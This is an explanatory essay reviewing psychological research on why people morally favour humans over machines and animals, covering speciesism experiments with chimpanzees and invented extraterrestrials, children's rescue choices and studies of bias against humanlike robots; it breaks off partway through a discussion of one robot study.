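# Why people morally favour humans over machines: species membership or judged qualities

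## The question and the rival explanations

People tend to protect, trust and excuse other people more readily than machines, even when the machine has done as well or better. ("Machine" here covers both physical robots and AI software.) Psychologists have measured this tendency in games, rescue dilemmas and ratings of blame, and philosophers disagree about whether it is justified. Why people have it is a separate question. They may favour a human simply because the human is human. Or they may think humans have qualities that machines lack, such as feeling, understanding, good motives or responsibility, in which case they would be expected to treat a machine equally well if they thought it had the same qualities.

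Suppose a river floods a care home at night. The porter on duty leaves the residents and runs to the basement garage to save his car. A robot that the home uses to move residents carries two of them upstairs and goes back down to look for a third. When a firefighter arrives, the water has trapped both the porter and the robot, and she has time to rescue only one.

Most people would presumably send her to the porter. Many of the same people might well say that the robot behaved better that night. Asked who should run the home's next evacuation, or sit with a frightened resident afterwards, they might choose either. "Whom do you favour?" can mean whom to rescue, whose act was better, or whom to put in charge or turn to for comfort, and an answer to one of these questions does not settle the others.

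The experimental results are mixed in the same way. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2024) reviews studies in which people blame a self-driving car more than a human driver for a comparable crash, but feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a human does. On who should decide, it cites a representative German sample who thought human experts got 20 to 30% of their predictions about loan defaults or reoffending wrong, but wanted a machine to get fewer than 10% wrong.

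Their review also includes a trust game, in which one player takes a risk on a second player, who can then repay the trust or keep the gain. The second players expected as much cooperation from machines as from humans, yet 75% of them repaid a human's trust and only 34% repaid a machine's. Low expectations cannot explain the gap, but it might arise because a machine has no obvious use for money. A survey of 160 such experiments found that 82% of the instructions left out what happened to the machine's winnings. So a player who does not repay a machine may be favouring humans as such, or may just think that there is nobody to let down.

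### Moral status, patients and agents

According to *The Grounds of Moral Status* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. The care home has good reason to stop anyone smashing its robot, because residents depend on it and a new one is expensive, but those reasons concern the residents and the budget. Kant objected to cruelty to animals for a similarly indirect reason, that it may lead us to treat people worse. The robot would have moral status only if there were some reason to spare it for its own sake.

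*Moral Status* offers a narrower analysis, on which a being has moral status only if it has interests, meaning that things can go well or badly for it, and our obligations toward it rest on those interests. Paintings and cars have no interests, so they have no moral status on this account. The analysis may be correct, but it builds one quality into the definition, and the dispute is about whether qualities are what count. The wider definition leaves this open.

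A moral patient is a being with moral status, which means that others can wrong it. A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly, and others can hold it responsible. Ordinary adults are both, while a newborn is only a patient. If anything can be an agent without being a patient, machines are the obvious candidates.

How people apply these notions depends a good deal on what sort of mind they see in something, which psychologists call mind perception. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, collected 2,399 online surveys in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a dog, God, a dead woman and a sociable robot called Kismet. Most surveys asked about one of 18 mental capacities. Factor analysis, a statistical method for reducing many correlated ratings to a few underlying scales, produced two scales. Experience, which covers capacities such as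 hunger, fear, pain and joy, accounted for 88% of the variance, and agency, which covers capacities such as self-control, planning and thought, accounted for 8%. The more agency people saw in a character, the more they thought it would deserve punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for experience). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more strongly with experience (0.85, against 0.26 for agency). People saw the robot as an agent with little experience. The wish to save a character from destruction correlated with both scales, so rescue choices reflect more than how much feeling people see in a character. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, argue that it is premature to conclude that people divide mental life into just these two parts. The two scales are still a useful starting point because they correspond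 so closely to the distinction between agents and patients.

So praising the lifting robot does not make it a patient. A patient is a being that others can help or harm, and an agent could deserve a lot of praise for what it did without being able to feel hurt. In *Moral Typecasting*, Gray and Wegner (2009) argue that the more people see someone as an agent, the less they see them as a patient. In their first study, 69 participants read that Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Sam and Roger were each either five or 25 years old. Participants held the five-year-old Sam less responsible than the adult Sam, and thought the five-year-old Roger felt more pain. Across seven studies, participants saw both people who do good and people who do harm as less vulnerable. If this carries over to machines, the robot's heroism could make it look less in need of rescue.

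Conduct can still affect moral standing in another way. In the six studies of *Perceiving the agency of harmful agents*, participants judged those who did harm to be less worthy of moral standing, apparently because they saw them as having less agency, whereas typecasting predicts they would see them as having more. So people may have granted the porter less standing because he ran to his car. That would narrow the gap between him and the robot, but it wouldn't show that anyone thinks the robot can be wronged.

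A stronger reason to save one being also doesn't establish that it has higher moral status, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. A parent has more reason to save her own child than a stranger's, though the two children have the same status. One being may also have more to lose. Some philosophers hold that death is much worse for an adult human than for a rabbit, and this alone would justify saving the human first. The firefighter might believe that the robot is a full moral patient and still save the porter, because the porter will die and the robot's software has a backup. *Humans first* (Caviola, Schubert and colleagues, 2022), the study of attitudes to animals that supplies much of the method for this question, treats a rescue choice as a sign of whom participants see as morally more important. But it uses "value" loosely enough to include stronger duties to help, so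 its results concern value in that loose sense.

### Three explanations

The species explanation is the hypothesis that people favour humans simply because they are human. Psychologists call this attitude speciesism, which means giving beings different moral worth according to their species. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2018) use the word descriptively. Many philosophers who use the word believe speciesism is unjustified, but whether they are right is a separate dispute.

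The attitude has two forms that are easy to confuse. Species-relativism is the view that every being should put its own species first. Species-absolutism is the view that humans are worth more, so even non-humans should put them first. Both views imply that a human rescuer should save the human, so, as Caviola and colleagues point out, one has to change the rescuer to tell them apart. If a second robot had reached the flooded basement, a relativist who counted robots as a kind of species would want it to save the first robot, while an absolutist would want it to save the porter.

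According to the quality explanation, people favour humans because they credit humans with valued qualities that a non-human could also have. Harris and Anthis (2021), in *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, reviewed 294 academic works and found that authors most often appealed to sentience or consciousness, while others proposed interests, autonomy, self-control, rationality, dignity, moral reasoning or virtue. Some of these seem relevant to being a patient and some to being an agent, so a quality explanation has to name the quality that matters for the preference at hand. For rescue, the natural candidate is feeling. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* notes that people typically regard beings that can experience the world as moral patients. Good motives seem more relevant when people judge an act, and understanding seems more relevant when they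 decide who should be in charge. Because the explanation is about the qualities people *credit* to humans and machines, it could be true even if people are wrong about what machines have.

The judged-qualities explanation does not easily explain why most people give newborns full moral standing, since newborns cannot reason or plan. Most people also give full standing to adults with severe cognitive impairments, some of whom have fewer of these abilities than some animals do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* identifies theories that base status on individual attributes as the main source of the claim that some humans lack full status. The species-typical explanation avoids this problem by proposing that people value an individual by the capacities normal for its species, whatever its own capacities are. A baby then counts fully because humans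 normally develop the ability to reason. By the same rule, a single machine that could feel might count for little, because machines normally feel nothing.

### A robot belongs to no species

All this vocabulary comes from work on animals, and it fits machines badly because a robot, unlike a chimpanzee, doesn't belong to any species. Saying that people rank a robot lower "because of its species" can only mean that they do so because it is not human, and a robot also differs from a human in several other ways.

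People may penalise anything that isn't human. In that case a chimpanzee, an intelligent extraterrestrial and a robot with equal abilities should all suffer roughly the same penalty. They may instead object to a non-living substrate (the material a mind runs on, such as living tissue or silicon). Then the extraterrestrial should do about as well as the chimpanzee, and the robot worse than either. Or people may be reacting to what is strange to them, much as they react to human outsiders. *Predicting the moral consideration of artificial intelligences* cites some support for this last explanation from research in which positive emotions predicted more willingness to interact with robots, as they do between human groups. If strangeness fully explained the preference for humans, the preference should fade as machines become ordinary.

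An experiment with one human and one robot cannot separate these explanations, because the robot is non-human, non-living and usually strange. Adding other beings helps. Participants in *Humans first* did not treat all non-human living things alike, giving more priority to extraterrestrials than to monkeys of similar ability. The word "robot" also adds noise. Harris and Anthis observe that definitions range from any machine that moves independently and performs complex actions to something humanlike in looks or behaviour, so one participant may picture a factory arm while another, reading the same sentence, pictures an android.

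### How a test could separate the explanations

In the basic design, participants choose between a human and a machine, and the experimenter varies whether the machine has less of some quality than the human, the same amount, or more. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of choices.

| Explanation | Machine has less of the quality | Equal | Machine has more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | Human first | Human first, by the same margin | Human first, by the same margin |
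| Quality | Human first | Tie | Machine first |
| Species-typical | Human first | Human first | Human first, unless machines of that type normally have the quality |
| Species and quality together | Human first, by a wide margin | Human first, by a smaller margin | Smaller still, with a reversal if the machine is far enough ahead |

The simplest model is P = s + wD, where P is the strength of the preference for the human, s is the bonus people give for being human, w is the weight they put on the quality, and D is the human's amount of that quality minus the machine's. If only species membership matters, w is zero and P does not change with D. If only the quality matters, s is zero, so P is zero when the human and the machine are equal and negative when the machine has more. If both matter, people are indifferent only when the machine leads by s/w. The middle column is the most informative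 because D is zero there, so any remaining preference is s.

Caviola and colleagues ran this design with chimpanzees and found a mixture of explanations. The species-typical explanation is hard to distinguish from the species explanation unless the experimenter also varies what is normal for the type, which Caviola and colleagues did with invented extraterrestrials. For judgements of conduct, the equivalent is to show everyone the same act or text and change only who is said to have produced it. The resulting change in ratings is the label effect.

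The middle column depends on participants believing what the experimenter tells them to assume, and they may not. Suppose they read that the robot feels exactly as much as the porter, but privately judge that it feels less, by an amount d. Their preference at supposed equality is then s + wd, but the experimenter, who thinks D is zero, attributes all of it to s. This disbelief makes a preference based on qualities look like one based on species, and a larger sample does not correct the error.

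In one of the chimpanzee studies, Caviola and colleagues told 296 people that certain humans and chimpanzees had "the exact same mental capacities", then checked whether they believed it by having them rate those capacities from 0 to 100. Forty-one, about one in seven, rated the chimpanzees at least five points lower. The researchers excluded them, and reported that the pattern was the same with everyone included. This is only partly reassuring, because participants can pass such a check by repeating what the instructions said. They may also accept that the two beings are equal overall while imagining that the human is better at something that matters more, such as moral judgement. The researchers acknowledge this second possibility but think it unlikely because their wording was so explicit.

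The difficulty is worse with machines. People generally agree that chimpanzees feel pain, but a participant who reads about a suffering robot has to accept that a machine can suffer, which many people doubt. Ranking machines low may also cause some of that doubt, since research on meat-eating has found that people play down the capacity to suffer of the animals they eat. A study might therefore find that people who see less feeling in robots are also less willing to save them, without showing which came first.

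## Humans against chimpanzees and extraterrestrials of equal ability

The clearest attempt to separate the species explanation from the quality explanation did not involve machines. In the six studies of *Humans first*, Caviola and colleagues asked participants which of two individuals in need should get help when only one could. They varied the individuals' species separately from their mental capacities. They recruited 2,217 Americans online and analysed the answers of 1,919, excluding mainly people who failed attention or comprehension checks.

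People may favour a human over a robot partly because many of them doubt that the robot feels anything. Few doubt that a chimpanzee feels. If people still save the human after reading that the chimpanzee has an equally good mind, doubts about machine feeling are unlikely to be the whole reason they favour humans. The studies therefore give a rough idea of how strong the preference is when the most obvious objection to machines doesn't apply. They only cover whom people would protect, not whose conduct people judge better or whom they want in charge.

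### Chimpanzees with human-level minds

Study 1b, with 253 participants, comes closest to the basic design. Participants first read about research that aims to enhance human thinking, and about the possibility of using the same technology on chimpanzees. They then made a series of choices about which of two patients with a potentially fatal disease to save, when there was only enough medicine for one. Each patient's mental capacities were low (the level of an animal), high (the level of a typical human) or extraordinary (above any human). Participants answered on a seven-point scale from 1 (definitely save the first patient) to 7 (definitely save the second), where 4 meant that either choice was equally right.

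Nine of the choices were between a human and a chimpanzee. The researchers grouped these by who had the greater capacities and averaged each person's three answers within each group.

| Who has the greater capacities | Human first | Equally right | Chimpanzee first | Average answer (4 is a tie) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The human | 85.0% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 2.01 |
| Neither | 70.0% | 26.9% | 3.1% | 2.50 |
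| The chimpanzee | 53.3% | 17.8% | 28.9% | 3.26 |

(The paper's discussion at one point gives the 53.3% to the chimpanzee. This is a slip, as its own table and statistics make clear.)

People's preference for the human weakened as the chimpanzee's mind improved, but on average they did not favour the chimpanzee even when it had the better mind. This is the pattern to expect if species and mental capacities both count. If only species mattered, the three rows would be the same, and if only capacities mattered, most people would call the middle row a tie and choose the chimpanzee in the bottom row.

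The participants were also divided in a way the averages don't show. Everyone answered all nine questions, so the differences between the rows give the minimum number of people who changed their answer. At least 15% put the human first when the human had the better mind but not when the two were equal. At least another 17% put the human first when the two were equal but not when the chimpanzee had the better mind. Mental capacities therefore determined whether about a third of the sample or more put the human first, while about half still leaned towards the human when the chimpanzee had the better mind.

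It is less clear how strongly that half favoured the human, because the researchers averaged three answers before counting. A participant who called two choices a tie and leaned slightly towards the human in the third counts as putting the human first. The 53.3% is also not statistically distinguishable from half, although the average answer in that row reliably favours the human. The paper's claim that most participants favoured humans is therefore well supported for equal minds but only just true for superior chimpanzees.

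The formula P = s + wD gives a rough idea of the sizes involved. P is how far the average answer falls below 4 (at most 3 points), s is the bonus for being human, D is the human's lead in ability, and w is the effect of each step of that lead. P was 1.50 when the two were equal, which is the estimate of s. It rose to 1.99 when the human was ahead and fell to 0.74 when the chimpanzee was ahead. If low, high and extraordinary are equally spaced steps, the average lead in the unequal groups was one and a third steps, so each step is worth about half a point. The chimpanzee would then need to lead by about three steps to draw level, but there are only two steps between an animal's mind and a superhuman one. The equal spacing is arbitrary, so "three" is only a rough figure, but it suggests that the tipping point, if there is one, lay beyond any ability the researchers described.

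Study 1a used more realistic beings. Its 250 participants read about scientists who studied how chimpanzees and cognitively impaired humans solve puzzles. Those with lower capacity, whether human or chimpanzee, were not self-aware, could not plan or tell right from wrong, and acted mostly on impulse. Those with higher capacity had some language, could make basic plans and could feel grief and guilt. Participants were told that all of them could feel pain and suffering equally. When the human and chimpanzee had equal capacity, 77.2% of participants chose to save the human at the lower level and 78.0% at the higher level. Between a lower-capacity human and a higher-capacity chimpanzee, 66.0% saved the human and 13.6% the chimpanzee.

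These figures leave out the 41 people who rated the chimpanzees' minds lower than the humans' despite the instructions. The researchers planned this exclusion because they suspected that playing down an animal's mind can be a way of devaluing the animal, and they wanted to know what people do when they accept that the minds are equal. This is the right choice for estimating s, but the main figures therefore omit one way a preference for humans may work, which is by making people think less of non-human minds. Including everyone did not change the pattern, nor did excluding the people who thought the chimpanzees suffered less.

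Participants also chose between members of the same species. In Study 1a, 48.0% put the more capable chimpanzee ahead of the less capable one, but only 32.4% did so with two humans, and 67.2% said it was equally right to save either human. Study 1b had a similar gap (61.7% for chimpanzees against 51.4% for humans). People who valued individuals purely for their capacities would have no reason to treat the two cases differently, so many participants seem to have thought that capacities matter less when the individuals are human.

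### Why extraterrestrials do better than monkeys

These results could still fit the species-typical explanation. People would favour an impaired human over a brilliant chimpanzee because most humans can reason and most chimpanzees are not brilliant. To test this, Caviola and colleagues needed a species whose typical ability they could set, so in Study 2 they invented extraterrestrials called Atlans.

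The 559 participants were in three groups. One group read that typical Atlans have complex language, culture and politics, but that a few severely disabled Atlans have minds like a monkey's. Another read that typical Atlans have basic minds and a few special ones have advanced minds. The third read about monkeys, including a few special ones with advanced minds. An Atlan with a given mind could therefore be normal for its species in one group and exceptional in another.

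If the species-typical explanation were right, participants would rank Atlans from the advanced species equal to humans and Atlans from the basic species below them. But 55.1% of participants put humans ahead of the advanced species and 60.2% put them ahead of the basic one, and the difference was not significant. The individual's own mental capacities mattered more. When participants compared an advanced Atlan from the advanced species with a human with basic capacities, the average answer was 4.03, almost exactly a tie. Answers varied widely, so the tie probably reflects disagreement among participants more than a general wish to decide by flipping a coin.

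The species-typical explanation cannot fully account for the findings, since many people preferred humans to a species with equally advanced minds. The researchers say that their findings rule it out altogether, but a small contribution is harder to exclude. In all four choices between a human and an Atlan, the Atlan did slightly better if it came from the advanced species, by 0.15 to 0.30 points on the seven-point scale. None of these differences was significant, but all were in the direction the explanation predicts. The study also checked whether participants had understood what was typical of the species, but not what they believed about the particular individuals. Several philosophers argue that species-typical capacities *ought* to count, which is a different question.

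Monkeys did much worse than either kind of Atlan, and 85.3% of participants put humans ahead of monkeys. The simplest version of the species explanation does not fit this result well. If only being human counted, participants should have penalised monkeys and Atlans equally, since neither is human.

Study 4 tested whether participants imagined that the Atlans had better minds. In it, 249 people read about monkeys or about Atlans with typically basic minds. On a scale where a typical human scored 100 for mental capacity, they gave a typical Atlan 43 and a typical monkey 40. The difference was not significant, and they rated the two about equally similar to humans. Even so, 81.8% put the human ahead of the monkey, while only 63.3% put the human ahead of the Atlan. The only rating that clearly differed was how far participants regarded each being as an animal, which averaged 6.5 out of 7 for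 the monkey and 4.3 for the Atlan.

Caviola and colleagues suggest that people may have a specific bias against animals, though they call this finding exploratory and weaker than their others. They also suggest that people may instead feel a special obligation towards extraterrestrials, or find a highly intelligent monkey harder to imagine than a highly intelligent extraterrestrial. Difficulty imagining intelligent monkeys can't be the full explanation, because people also favoured extraterrestrials over monkeys when both had basic minds, and an ordinary monkey is easy to imagine.

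People do not seem to penalise all non-humans equally, so we can't assume that the chimpanzee results apply to robots. People might not have the same objections to a robot as to an animal, but still give it less moral weight because it is not alive.

Study 4 also asked some participants whether they would actively harm the non-human to help the human. Fewer were willing: 57% would harm the monkey and 35.1% the Atlan. The monkey fared worse than the Atlan by about as much as in the rescue question. The two questions are hard to compare directly because participants could refuse to act in the harm question, while either answer to the rescue question meant helping someone. Still, many people who would save a human first would clearly not hurt a non-human to do it.

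### Loyalty to one's own kind, or higher worth

A human who saves another human might be acting on species-relativism (loyalty to their own species) or on species-absolutism. Study 3a separated the two by making the rescuer a human for some participants and a chimpanzee for others. Its 394 participants read that an accident had trapped some chimpanzees and some impaired humans of comparable ability, and that only the rescuer could get food to either group. They were asked what the rescuer should ethically do.

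When participants had to pick one group, 79% said the human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said the chimpanzee should feed the chimpanzees. This result lies between pure relativism, under which the two figures would match, and pure absolutism, under which most participants would have told the chimpanzee to feed the humans.

Study 3b repeated the test with 214 people, using beings who all had human-level minds: humans, Atlans and a second extraterrestrial species, the Bredlans. With the Bredlans included, a rescuer could choose between two extraterrestrials of different species.

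| Choice | Rescuer | Save the first | Flip a coin | Save the second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human or Atlan | Human | 55.8% | 43.2% | 1.0% |
| Human or Atlan | Atlan | 13.6% | 46.3% | 40.1% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Human | 2.9% | 95.2% | 1.9% |
| Atlan or Bredlan | Atlan | 45.5% | 48.2% | 6.3% |
| Human or Bredlan | Human | 48.1% | 50.9% | 1.0% |
| Human or Bredlan | Atlan | 18.2% | 71.8% | 10.0% |

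Flipping a coin was the most common answer in every row but the first. So when the beings compared had minds like ours, roughly half of the participants did not think that even a human should favour a human. The preference for humans was much weaker here than it was against chimpanzees.

The last row is the purest test of absolutism. An Atlan has no connection to the human or the Bredlan, so participants who want it to save the human presumably think that humans are worth more. Only 18.2% chose the human, against 10.0% who chose the Bredlan. The average answer was 0.26 points from a tie on the seven-point scale, a small but statistically significant difference. The fourth row is the equivalent test of loyalty, since no human is involved, and its average was 0.76 points from a tie. If the effects of loyalty and higher worth add up, participants should favour a human over an Atlan by about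 1.02 points when the rescuer is human. The observed figure was 1.15, so adding the two effects works fairly well, and loyalty makes up about three-quarters of the predicted total.

Applying the same arithmetic to Study 3a gives loyalty a smaller share. On the seven-point version of the question, participants favoured humans by 1.10 points when the rescuer was human and chimpanzees by 0.15 points when the rescuer was a chimpanzee. These results imply about 0.6 points for loyalty and 0.5 for higher worth. People therefore seem to give humans a larger absolute advantage over chimpanzees than over clever extraterrestrials, which may again be related to attitudes to animals.

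Caviola and colleagues compare species-relativism to the attitude of an American who says "America first" and accepts that a French person will put France first. Such an American need not think the French matter less. Similarly, part of the bonus people give to humans may have nothing to do with moral status. The researchers had expected absolutism to be stronger among religious participants, since several religions give humans a special place in creation, but found no such link.

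### The Speciesism Scale

Experiments like these measure a preference in particular dilemmas. Caviola, Everett and Faber (2019), in *The moral standing of animals*, treated speciesism as an attitude that some people hold more strongly than others, and developed a questionnaire, the Speciesism Scale, to measure it. Respondents say how far they agree with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Speciesism predicted how much people gave to animal charities, how much time they would spend helping animals and what food they chose, beyond what related measures already predicted. (Other researchers have since adapted the scale to robots.)

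Scores on the scale are also linked to attitudes towards human groups. *Liking but devaluing animals* (Caviola and Capraro, 2020) summarises research connecting speciesism with some of the same beliefs as racism and sexism, including social dominance orientation, roughly the view that some groups should rank above others. This fits the idea that people favour humans partly because humans are their own group, as they favour their own nation or religion.

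A high score does not show why someone ranks animals lower. A person who thinks that no animal can reason, and that reasoning is what counts, could agree with the statement just quoted without caring about species at all. The better evidence in the 2019 paper is that people valued some species less than others even after the researchers statistically controlled for beliefs about the animals' intelligence and sentience. But if the ratings used to measure those beliefs are imperfect, some of the beliefs' influence will remain in the data and look like an effect of species. This is a reason to prefer experiments such as *Humans first*, where the researchers tell participants what to assume about the minds, though participants may not believe what they are told.

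In Study 1a, scores were related to participants' choices in ways that made sense. Participants with higher scores were more inclined to save the human in every choice between a human and a chimpanzee. They were also more inclined to rank chimpanzees by their mental capacities, but not more inclined to rank humans that way.

### Humans who cannot suffer

Studies can also match humans and animals in ability by lowering the human's mental capacity instead of raising the animal's. *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?* (Kahane and Caviola, 2022) reviews ten studies, with 4,662 participants, of when people think it acceptable to sacrifice some individuals to save others. In one study, 918 people read about a deadly virus that threatened 100 individuals. The only way to find a vaccine was to infect ten healthy individuals of the same species, who would die. On a scale from 1 (absolutely wrong)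 to 7 (absolutely right), participants rated this 2.85 on average when all the individuals were human, 4.33 when they were pandas and 4.85 when they were pigs. When asked how many individuals they would have to save to make the killing right, 65% said that no number of humans saved could justify killing ten.

The victims and survivors in this dilemma belong to the same species, so the result can't come from a tendency to favour one's own side in a conflict between species. People seem to give each human stronger protection than each animal against being used for the benefit of others. But ordinary humans and ordinary pigs also have different minds, so we can't tell from this dilemma whether people give that protection because of species or because of qualities.

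Caviola and colleagues cite earlier experiments that are more telling. People were more willing to harm animals than humans, even when the humans were severely impaired or had no mental capacities at all, like patients in a persistent vegetative state. A human with no mental capacities cannot think or suffer, so neither ability can explain why people would rather harm an animal that can do both.

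A defender of the quality explanation could reply that participants may doubt the patient's mind has really gone, or hope for a recovery. They may also be thinking of the family, or of what the patient would have wanted. These are real differences between a patient and a pig, and they have nothing to do with species as such. But they are also quite different from the usual quality explanation, which holds that an individual counts because of what it can think or feel now.

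### Children

If people favoured humans only because they had noticed that humans are cleverer or feel more, children who had noticed the same things should favour humans about as much as adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 207 children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, one carrying humans and the other dogs or pigs, in varying numbers, and to choose which one to save. When the choice was between one human and 100 dogs, 71% of the children saved the dogs, while almost all the adults saved the human.

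A majority of the children also saved ten pigs over one human, which suggests they weren't choosing only out of a liking for dogs. Control questions about worms and plates were there to catch children who were just picking the bigger number. In a second, smaller study, the researchers asked what "Mr. X", a man who always does the right thing, would do. Children again favoured humans less strongly, so the first result probably didn't just reflect whom they were fond of. The researchers conclude that people probably learn from those around them to see humans as far more important. The data fit that conclusion, but the studies compared children and adults at one point in time, so they can't show whether the cause is teaching or simply growing up.

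In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) found that children and adults rated the minds of humans and animals about equally, so different beliefs about minds do not seem to explain the gap. To check this, they told 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain, about half of them children, a story in which a magical snowfall made some humans and monkeys much cleverer and others much less clever. The story stated that all the humans and monkeys could feel emotions and pain equally. Participants then chose whom to save from two sinking boats.

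If saving the person counts as 1, saving the monkey as −1 and "can't decide" as 0, American adults averaged 0.62 and Spanish adults 0.60 when the two were equally clever, while the children averaged 0.14 and 0.18. Adults clearly favoured the person for being human, and children did so much less. Intelligence also affected the children's choices. They preferred a "super smart" monkey, cleverer than any human, to a clever person (−0.41 and −0.45).

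When the monkey was super-smart, adults' preference for the person fell to 0.20 in the United States and 0.09 in Spain. A large enough lead in intelligence removed most of the human bonus. It removed less in Study 1b, where the average answer still clearly favoured the human. *Becoming Speciesist* also found no clear sign that adults care more about intelligence in monkeys than in humans, so the asymmetry in the chimpanzee studies may not be robust.

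The Spanish participants also had to choose between one person and five monkeys. When all were equally clever, the adults leaned slightly towards the monkeys (−0.16). When only the person was clever, they leaned slightly towards the person (0.15). In the sinking-boats study, by contrast, almost all the American adults saved one human over 100 dogs. The comparison is loose because the countries and animals were different. But the Spanish participants had also read that monkeys feel as much as people do, and the Americans had read nothing similar. The belief that animals feel less may explain much of the preference for humans in ordinary choices between humans and animals. Without that belief, being human may count for only enough to outweigh a few animals.

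### Could people be imagining leftover differences?

One could still object to the estimates of the human bonus because participants may have accepted that the two minds were equal overall but imagined that the human had, say, a better moral sense or deeper friendships.

General disbelief that the beings had equal abilities seems unlikely to explain the results of Study 1b. On the rough calculation above, being human was worth about three steps of mental capacity, so participants would have had to imagine a gap wider than the one between an animal's mind and a superhuman one, immediately after reading that there was no gap. The calculation is weaker evidence against the possibility that participants imagined a difference in one unstated quality they cared about intensely. If they cared far more about the ability to love than about general cleverness, for example, a small imagined difference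 in that ability could produce a large preference.

The studies with non-human rescuers are better evidence here. If participants secretly thought humans had some superior quality, that would be a reason for anyone to save the human, including an Atlan. Such a belief could therefore be mistaken for absolutism, but it can't explain why participants wanted Atlans to save Atlans and humans to save humans. In Study 3b, loyalty made up about three-quarters of the preference, so beliefs about superior qualities could account for at most the remaining quarter. In the chimpanzee version, they could account for at most a little under half. Loyalty is the part of the preference that most clearly depends on species, yet it doesn't require anyone to think humans are worth more.

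*Becoming Speciesist* also lists several differences that have nothing to do with the mind and that it did not control for, including lifespan, wellbeing, how harmful or disgusting a being seems, and how similar it is to humans. Lifespan is the most obvious problem because humans usually live longer than monkeys or chimpanzees. Someone who wanted to save as many years of life as possible would therefore save the human without caring about species or intelligence. For the same reason, they would save a tortoise with a long life ahead of it, at least if the tortoise's years were worth as much.

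Participants may also have given the answer they thought was respectable. This could bias the results in either direction, since some people might be embarrassed to say they would abandon a human and others to admit a prejudice. As Caviola and colleagues acknowledge, all their findings come from online self-reports about beings the participants had never met, and it is unclear how the same people would behave in a real emergency.

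Studies of machines could usefully include a rescuer with no ties to either side. Suppose an Atlan reached the flooded care home and could save either the porter or a robot with the same mental capacities. Loyalty would give the Atlan no reason to choose the porter. If participants still wanted it to save him, they would have to think that humans are worth more, or that the robot lacked something after all.

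## Humans against robots said to be indistinguishable from them

When researchers tell people that a chimpanzee has the same mental capacities as a human, most accept it while they answer a questionnaire. They accept the same claim about a robot less readily. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine "perfectly humanlike" robots that nobody could tell apart from people. Participants were still less comfortable with these robots than with humans, and most seem to have thought that the robots had no consciousness or soul.

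The researchers call this "anti-robot speciesism", a tendency to deny robots humanlike capacities because people want to favour their own species.

The researchers note that people have good reasons to rate today's robots below humans, because these robots can do less. A perfect robot would remove those reasons. If people judged robots by their capabilities, they would treat a perfect robot much as they treat a human. If they don't, the researchers infer that they are motivated to put humans first. This inference holds only if participants believe that the perfect robot has everything a human has, internally as well as outwardly.

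The researchers suspect that part of the cause is biological essentialism, the belief that members of a living kind share a hidden, permanent nature that makes them what they are. People have a similar feeling about art when they sense that an exact copy of a painting lacks something the original has but can't say what. In interviews before the studies, most people preferred humans to perfect robots, and many eventually cited biology as the reason. They said that being a living organism is valuable in itself, and that living beings have things robots lack, such as consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning.

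Someone who values life in itself will prefer the human however rich the robot's inner life is. This isn't quite a preference for the human species, since chimpanzees are alive too. Someone who thinks only living things can feel will prefer the human because the human can feel, which is the quality explanation combined with a theory about where feeling comes from.

### One face with two labels

In Study 1, 204 participants watched a video of one of the most lifelike robot heads at the time, then each saw a photograph. One group saw a real person and was told so. A second group saw the same photographs but read that they showed an advanced humanoid robot. A third group saw one of today's humanlike robots, which still look artificial. Participants said how "creeped out", uneasy and unnerved they would feel interacting with what they had seen, and the researchers turned the answers into a comfort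 score.

Studies 2, 3 and 5 also presented a human as a robot, but asked about a shop. All the scales ran from 0 to 10.

| Study | What participants rated | Human | "Perfect" robot | Today's robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Comfort with an interaction | 7.01 | 5.67 | 4.30 |
| 2 | Comfort shopping at a pharmacy | 9.11 | 5.35 | 3.92 |
| 3 | Service in a health shop | 6.83 | 5.27 | – |
| 5 | Service in a shop | 6.44 | 5.67 | – |

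The human and the perfect robot had the same picture, so the differences between them come from the label. These differences range from 0.77 points in Study 5 to 3.76 in Study 2, too widely for a single figure to summarise. The perfect robot did better than today's robots wherever the researchers compared them, which suggests that people don't treat all robots alike.

These ratings measure whom people want to deal with as customers, which is different from moral concern, since a person could be happy to buy vitamins from a machine they wouldn't save from a fire. The researchers chose shops because they reasoned that biology shouldn't matter much there, whereas it might in childcare or friendship. The choice also reflects an older commercial interest. Schmitt (2020), in *Speciesism*, had already predicted a bias against even "perfect" AI and robots and described it as a barrier to their commercial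 adoption.

Study 2 was the first to measure what people thought the robot lacked. Its 301 participants rated how much the pharmacy employee seemed to have consciousness and a soul. The human scored 8.60, the perfect robot 1.68 and today's robot 0.90, so a completely human face raised the robot's score by less than a point.

People who credited the employee with more consciousness and soul were more comfortable, with a correlation of 0.63 across all three groups but only 0.18 among those who rated one of the two robots. Most of the overall correlation therefore comes from the human scoring high on both measures, and many other differences between humans and robots could produce the same result.

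The researchers expected people to deny robots "intangible" qualities in particular, because a denial is easier to sustain when nobody can check it. In a preliminary study, 98 people rated consciousness, a soul, empathy, the ability to experience meaning and contemplation of one's own existence as more intangible than tangible. But people who were honestly uncertain would doubt the same qualities. Someone who reads that a robot moves and talks exactly like a human learns about its visible abilities but has to guess about the hidden ones.

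### Does biology explain the gap?

In Study 3, which is central to the researchers' case, 201 participants saw a woman who supposedly worked in a health-and-wellness shop. Half read that she represented a robot of the near future, "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way". All participants rated the service they would expect, then how much they considered her a living organism and a biological being, and finally how much they thought she had consciousness, a soul, empathy and the ability to experience meaning. The human averaged 7.62 for biology and 7.01 for inner qualities, while the robot averaged 0.95 and 1.72.

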